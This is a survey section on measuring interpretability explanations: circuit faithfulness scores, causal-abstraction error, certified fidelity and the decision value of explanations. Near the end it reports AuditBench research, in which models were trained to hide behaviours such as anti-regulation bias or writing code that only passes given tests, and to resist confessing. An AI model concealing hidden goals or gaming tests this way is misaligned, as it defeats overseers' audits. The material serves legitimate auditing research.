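Mueller and colleagues score a circuit C by how much of the network's preference for the right answer it reproduces. Let m be the difference between the network's raw scores for two answers, the one that is correct for the prompt and the one that would be correct for a modified prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. They compute f for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections, and plot it against size. The area under the curve measures how well a method finds components that help with the task. The area between the curve and the line f = 1, called the *circuit–model distance*, measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the network's, and 0 is best.

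On the Mary-and-John task, random circuits had distances of about 0.7 in four language models. The best general method, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection, had distances between 0.01 and 0.04. On hard science questions, its distance for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.22.

A faithfulness of 1 does not guarantee matching outputs. Suppose m is 2 for the network on each of two prompts, and 0 with everything ablated. If m for the circuit is 5 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, the circuit's average is also 2, so f computed from the averages is 1. But on the second prompt, the network gives the right answer 88% of the probability shared by the two answers, while the circuit gives it 27%, so the worst-case disagreement is 0.61.

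MIB also uses interchange intervention accuracy to test how well methods locate variables such as the carry. On easy science questions, selecting from an autoencoder's latents gave lower accuracy than selecting from the raw activations. For the carry, no method exceeded 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues leave out every example the network gets wrong, so these scores don't cover the failures an engineer would want to debug.

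### Errors between causal models

Research on causal models outside interpretability has produced measures closer to the deficiency. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that the errors of successive simplifications should add up in a predictable way. In their example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. The first simplification removes the influence of one, and the second removes the influence of the other. With both air conditioners set to the maximum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. By our calculation, the corresponding total variation distances are 0.22, 0.16 and 0.38. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the overall distance cannot exceed the sum of the distances for the steps. Rischel and Weichwald's proposed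 error measure has the same property.

Like the deficiency, their measure is meant for cases where nobody knows what the model will be used for. They also require the modeller to specify how to carry out each intervention on the simple model in the detailed one. For example, a diet can change total cholesterol by changing either of two kinds, which have different effects, so the error depends on which diets are allowed.

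*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) defines four measures, two of which correspond to the two directions of the deficiency. *Interventional consistency* compares the detailed model's result, converted to the coarse model's categories, with the coarse model's result. *Interventional information loss* compares the coarse model's result, converted to the detailed categories, with the detailed model's result. The other two measures make similar comparisons but start from interventions on the coarse model.

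Consistency alone is a poor measure of what an abstraction loses. A coarse model with only one possible outcome has zero consistency error, because its outcomes can never differ. As with activations and latents, the loss appears only when measured in the opposite direction.

Like the deficiency, Zennaro and colleagues' measure takes the largest error over all interventions, but it uses a different distance and a fixed conversion instead of the best simulator. When one coarse category covers several detailed ones, the conversion splits its probability equally among them. Suppose a detailed model distinguishes healthy, mildly ill and severely ill people, and a coarse one merges the two ill categories. Half of smokers and a fifth of non-smokers are ill, and 90% of ill people in both groups are mildly ill. With an equal split, the total variation error is 0.2 for smokers and 0.08 for non-smokers.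 A simulator that assigns 90% of the probability of illness to mild illness and 10% to severe illness makes no error for either group, so the deficiency is zero.

### Certified fidelity and the choice of interventions

Interpretability researchers usually report fidelity as a single number from a few thousand tests, and they often check the result while the tests are still running. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides margins of error that remain valid however often they check. The researcher must specify a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and the method estimates the average score over both.

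The simplest version widens the usual margin. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a sample size fixed in advance. A second version simulates a gambler for each candidate value of the true average. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the program rules out a value if the gambler betting against it reaches 20. This version needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests when scores vary little.

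Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of these units' values with their values on another image. The estimated fidelity depended heavily on how many were swapped:

| Method of simplification | Fidelity, each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Fidelity, each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
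| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with fitted linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

The betting method needed 64 tests to certify that the first simplification had a fidelity of at least 0.90 with light swapping, but no simplification could be certified at that level with heavy swapping. The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but reporting only the first column would give a very different impression of how good they are.

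As in the 99% example, a certified average limits the weighted deficiency but not the worst case. Asiaee's method can direct more tests at suspected failures and reweight the results to keep the average correct. This slowed certification but helped find failures, and a single confirmed failure raises the worst-case disagreement to 1. Asiaee adds that the method cannot establish whether a score measures the right thing.

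### Faithfulness scores that prefer a worse circuit

Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the signals that reach the components inside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called this *context distortion* and tested whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and scored each circuit's faithfulness using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs and the circuit's. To judge which circuit was actually better, they looked at the circuits' answers on separate prompts. In most tasks, they measured how often these answers matched the network's.

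For circuits from four automatic search methods, on four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse circuit had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. It was worse by only 1 or 2 percentage points on average, and with 100 test prompts, some of these differences may be due to chance. The kind of ablation mattered more. In one set of circuits for comparing years, the worse circuit had the better score in 4.4% of pairs under resampling, with an average performance gap of 1.2 points. When zeros replaced the signals from outside the circuit, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, with an average gap of 25.5 points.

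Geng and colleagues then took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, a restoration corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. The surrounding signals can therefore determine which circuit ranks higher, but distortion may not explain 96% of errors, because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and such a search might also reverse correct rankings.

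Some of the disagreement needs no such explanation, because divergence and answer agreement are different losses and can rank the same pair of circuits differently. The yardstick is also imperfect because it too relies on resampling. Measuring a deficiency would involve the same difficulty, since a circuit has no outputs to compare until someone decides what replaces the rest of the network.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

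An engineer who wants to repair one behaviour needs a circuit that is the same from one example to the next and that other behaviours don't depend on. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on six tasks and five language models. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the most influence on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They then removed each task's circuit and measured the accuracy on every task. With one common method of measuring influence, they found:

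| Units | Share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | Extra fall in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of large components recur across examples, but removing such a circuit damages unrelated tasks about as much as its own task. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but include few of the neurons that matter for any one example. In the one model where they were tested, circuits made of autoencoder latents resembled those made of neurons.

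A deficiency computed on one task's prompts would not show whether other tasks also use the circuit. A circuit could reproduce the network's outputs perfectly on addition, but an engineer who altered it could still damage the network's answers to science questions. To detect this risk, the states would have to include prompts from other tasks, run with the circuit altered.

The choice of method affects which circuit researchers find. Li and Subramani's two methods of measuring influence produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components. One of these methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits that shared 56%.

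### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this kind of instability as a statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues' experiments show. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results.

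It defines an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about a network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero. The quality of an explanation e is its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L if the questions are swaps, all equally likely, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Worst-case disagreement replaces the average with a maximum.

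Under either version, several incompatible explanations may have the lowest error. The paper calls a task *identifiable* if only one does, and argues that most of the common tasks in interpretability are not. New questions can solve this problem, but more data on the same questions cannot. For example, suppose a network has two components that each detect harmful requests, and it refuses if either one does. On ordinary inputs the two always agree, so a circuit with either component alone matches the network perfectly and has a deficiency of zero. If we ablate one component, the network still refuses harmful requests, but the circuit with only that component no longer does. Once the list of states includes both ablations, only the circuit with both components matches the network in every state.

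## What an explanation is worth to the person or model that reads it

An operator who sees a list of active latents can usually read the request as well, so the list adds to the operator's evidence. The deficiency, however, describes what happens when one source replaces another. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure the value of added evidence by the gain in one specified decision.

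### The value of information

They score decisions by utility, which is higher for better outcomes. For losses from 0 to 1, we can take the utility to be 1 minus the loss. Let R(V) be the highest average utility that an ideal reader can reach from a source V. This reader knows how often each observation occurs in each state, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the best action. R(nothing) is the average utility of the best fixed action. The *value of information* of V is

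R(V) − R(nothing)

For example, suppose someone has to name one of two equally likely states using either instrument H, which is right 90% of the time, or instrument Z, which is right 70% of the time. R(nothing) is 0.5, so H has a value of 0.4 and Z has a value of 0.2. Replacing H with Z raises the risk by the difference, 0.2.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values for an explanation:

- The *theoretic value* is R(input) − R(nothing), the most an ideal reader can gain by looking at each case. It is the same for every explanation. They divide it into what the explanation provides on its own, R(explanation) − R(nothing), and the remainder, R(input) − R(explanation).
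- The *human-complementary value* is R(input) − R(human decisions). The second term is what an ideal reader could achieve after seeing only the decisions that people made without the explanation. The difference measures the useful information that people have not yet used.
- The *behavioural value* is the average utility that people reach with the explanation minus what they reach without it. Measuring it takes an experiment, and it can be negative.

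The remainder R(input) − R(explanation) is the rise in risk for someone who must decide from the explanation alone. It is the same kind of quantity as the ℓ-deficiency, with the input in place of the activations.

### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

Their Proposition 1 concerns explanations that are a fixed function of the input and the model's prediction. For any such explanation,

R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

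Someone who has the input and the prediction can compute the explanation, and someone who is also given the explanation can ignore it. Each set of information is therefore a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem the two are equally good for every decision.

The proposition holds whether the explanation is brilliant or gibberish, so adding it to the input leaves the deficiency at zero in both directions. The deficiency measures the information an approximation loses but, like any score that respects Blackwell's order, it cannot improve just because the approximation is easier to understand.

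Deficiency can rank explanations in the wrong order. In an example of our own, the text of a request contains the same information as H, so an ideal reader would be right 90% of the time, but a busy operator who reads it is right only 70% of the time. An explanation computed from the text is right 85% of the time, and the operator's accuracy rises by 0.15 when they follow it, even though its deficiency with respect to the text is 0.05. A reversible scrambling of the text has a deficiency of 0 but does not help the operator.

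Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that anyone who offers people explanations assumes that those people are not ideal decision-makers. They describe two ways this might happen. Some readers take in only a noisy version of the input, and an explanation may help them find the relevant part. Others have the right probabilities but choose their actions unreliably, and an explanation may help them judge whether to trust the model's prediction. But a reader who knows nothing about how inputs and predictions relate to the state cannot judge the explanation, and benefits only if it directly reveals the state.

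### What real readers gain and lose

Since real readers are limited, one can argue that the value of an explanation has to be measured on them. An explanation may also make their decisions worse. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that, for a class of losses that includes squared error and log loss, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. They pay particular attention to people who treat two sources as independent when both rely on the same evidence.

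The same mistake is possible with latents. Suppose half of requests are harmful, and an operator who reads them judges correctly 70% of the time. An error has a loss of 1, and sending a request to a reviewer has a loss of 0.2. Knowing how unreliable their judgment is, the operator sends everything to the reviewer, for an average loss of 0.2. Then the company adds a latent to the display. The latent is also right 70% of the time, but it responds to the same words and always agrees with the operator. An operator who mistakes this for independent confirmation multiplies the odds, (0.7/0.3)², and becomes 84% confident. Deciding without a review now seems better, and the average loss rises to 0.3. The latent's new information is worth 0, the penalty is 0.1, and the deficiency does not change.

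Experiments with people have given mixed results. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed one in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised their accuracy by 0.10, and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08. But highlighting random words raised it by 0.07, so the content of the explanations may have had nothing to do with much of the gain. In a second experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Nearly all of these explanations contained almost no information that even an ideal reader could have used to improve on the participants' own decisions. A pilot study without explanations could have shown this before the experiment, although here the analysis came after the results.

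In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a test, designed in advance, in which 421 people estimated house prices and then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Two models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the experimenters had disguised so that people could not interpret them. Its predictions therefore contained more information that people lacked. An ideal reader who already had the participants' estimates could have reduced the average error by another 4.6 percentage points with this model and 2.0 with the other. The participants' errors fell by 6.24 and 5.96 points, respectively. They could improve by more than the ideal reader because the ideal reader had already corrected their systematic mistakes. The theory predicted the right order, but the difference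 was small and the confidence intervals overlapped. Highlighting the features that carried the missing information increased the reduction to 6.94 points for the model with disguised features.

### An alignment audit with a language model as the reader

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied their method to sparse autoencoders. They trained one transformer on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they chose one of the two networks at random and had it continue the text. The state is which network produced the continuation.

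They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and the language model Qwen3-14B wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it. Each explanation listed the one to five most important latents with their descriptions. Qwen3-14B also stood in for the human judges: it read the comment and the continuation, with or without the explanation, and answered yes or no to whether the network was toxic or harmful. The utility was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

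| Latents shown | Gain in accuracy from the explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

For an ideal reader, the value of the explanation alone increased up to three latents, then levelled off at about 96% of the full theoretic value. The fourth and fifth latents added almost nothing that an ideal reader could use, yet Qwen's gain doubled with them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman infer that Qwen was not extracting all the available information and suggest remedies such as training. Without the ideal reader's score, one might have blamed the autoencoder for Qwen's small gains.

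Proposition 1 does not apply to this experiment. The networks were assigned at random, so the comment reveals nothing about the state, and the latents can help only because they depend on which network processed the comment. The explanation can be valuable even to an ideal reader who sees the comment and its continuation, because that reader does not have the network's activations.

The ideal reader's score is an estimate. Simple counting fails for texts, as it does for activation vectors, because each one occurs only once. To avoid overfitting, Guo, Ustun and Hullman *coarsen* the data. A program sorts similar explanations into groups, then sorts similar inputs into smaller groups within each combination of explanation group and prediction. It estimates the probability of each state in each group from one part of the data and tests the resulting decisions on the other. It rejects any grouping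 whose average utility is more than about 0.005 lower on the second part than on the first, and keeps the best of those that remain.

Because each group of inputs also identifies a group of explanations, the audit's theoretic value of the "input" is really the value of the comment, the network's output and the explanation together. The program considered at most 100 groups, so the levelling-off at three latents may partly reflect this limit. Qwen saw the full texts, although Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn that the readers in a study should see the coarsened evidence, because otherwise they might exceed the supposed maximum.

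The result is also limited to two networks, one of each kind, so the accuracy measures how well a reader can tell these two apart, not how well a reader could recognise toxic training in general. Each decision also concerns a single comment, whereas an auditor can test the same network on thousands. If a reader is right on 54% of comments whichever network it is, and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 comments is right about 99% of the time. Small gains per comment could therefore matter a great deal in an audit, or not at all if the reader makes the same mistakes on most comments.

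### How well a language model stands in for a person

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 language models adapted versions of five human studies of explanations. For four of the studies, they compared how the models and the people ranked the kinds of explanation. For the other, they compared how willingness to follow advice varied with the effort the advice required. The average rank correlation was 0.65. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three of the studies had only three conditions, and a random order of three correlates positively with the human order half the time. In the study closest to debugging, where participants used explanations to improve a classifier, only 5 of the 14 models had correlations with confidence intervals entirely above zero.

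Kenny and colleagues also explain that a model will rank two explanations as people do if its errors on them differ by less than the true difference between the explanations. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02, like those in the audit, leave very little room for error. Kenny and colleagues did not test Qwen3-14B. In the audit, it also read descriptions it had written itself, which it may have understood better than a person would.

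*ConSim* (2025) uses language models to read concept-based explanations, but states that these models do not replace studies with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study in which participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carried out tasks with an AI agent, describes simulated users as unreliable proxies for people.

A language model can also be the intended reader, since AI agents now carry out audits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and resist admitting to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. Adding autoencoder latents helped little overall. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for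 the model to continue, raised the figure to 58.0%.

The latents sometimes contained the right information. One model was biased against AI regulation, and latents about regulation helped the agent find this in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. Its active latents included one for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating, which a low deficiency would not have prevented.

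### Comparing explanations when the loss is unknown

If the states are known but the loss is not, an explanation's value for one task may not be enough. For two states, Guo, Ustun and Hullman use a result from Hu and Wu that reduces all possible losses to a simple family, the *V-shaped scoring rules*. Each rule has a threshold μ, called the kink, and the reader's score depends on whether their probability of harm is above or below it. For μ up to 0.5, this is a choice between flagging and passing a request, with a loss of 1 for a miss and μ/(1 − μ) for a false alarm. Our operator's original losses of 1 and 0.2 correspond to a kink of 1/6. For μ above 0.5, the loss is 1 for a false alarm and (1 − μ)/μ for a miss.

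If one source is at least as valuable as another at every kink, it is at least as good for every loss. A researcher can approximate this test with a grid of kinks. For H and Z with equally likely states, some of the values are:

| Kink | Loss from a false alarm | Value of H | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

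H is at least as good as Z in every row, as it should be. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also define a worst-case value, the smallest value over all kinks from 0 to 1. As defined, this is zero for every source, even a perfect one, because false alarms have no loss at a kink of 0 and the reader can flag everything without any information. The useful comparison is therefore the one at each kink.

A grid can establish which source is better, but its largest gap can be smaller than the deficiency, so it is not a limit on what someone could lose. For the alarm and the probe score compared earlier, the largest gap on the grid with equally likely states is 0.037, but the deficiency is 0.062. The gap of 0.062 arises when the operator can send requests to a reviewer. That decision problem combines two V-shaped rules, one with a kink at 0.159 and one at 0.841, each with a weight of 0.84. The weights add up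 to 1.68, and 1.68 × 0.037 = 0.062.

| Measure | What the researcher must specify | What it measures | Credit for being understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for one task, ideal reader | States, their probabilities and the loss | Best possible gain in that task | No |
| Worst case over the grid, kink by kink | Two states and their probabilities | Whether one source is at least as good for every loss | No |
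| Deficiency | States | Largest rise in risk for any loss from 0 to 1 | No |
| Behavioural value | States, their probabilities, the loss and the readers | Actual gain for those readers in that task | Yes |

### The case for tasks, and the next task

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. In their view, the field lacks the clear signals of success that benchmarks provide elsewhere in machine learning, and researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with each other. They want researchers to compare these methods with simple alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to test whether explanations improve people's decisions. They treat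 understandability as separate from faithfulness, since an accurate explanation may still be unusable.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity but could not work out what a lower, non-zero error meant. They learned more from *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks chosen to track a larger goal. For example, tests showed that their prediction that probes on a few latents would generalise better to unfamiliar data was mostly false. A deficiency would have shown what their reconstruction error meant for decisions, but it would not have tested that prediction, which was about what a limited classifier learns from limited data.

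The main objection is that success on a chosen task may not predict success on the next one. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compares interpretability with glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when artisans made lenses for spectacles. Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope, which impressed the Venetian Senate because it could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Testing the telescope on ships would not have measured the use that turned out to matter most. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind proposal, raises the related problem that researchers may not notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal.

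Results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem even in auditing. They trained some models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then used two methods to teach the models not to confess. On the easiest combination, five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points, so someone who had tested them only on the easiest models would have wrongly recommended them for the hardest ones.

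A small deficiency would protect an ideal reader if the losses changed, but not if the reader faced a new question, such as whether the person asking is a child, because that question adds states to the list.
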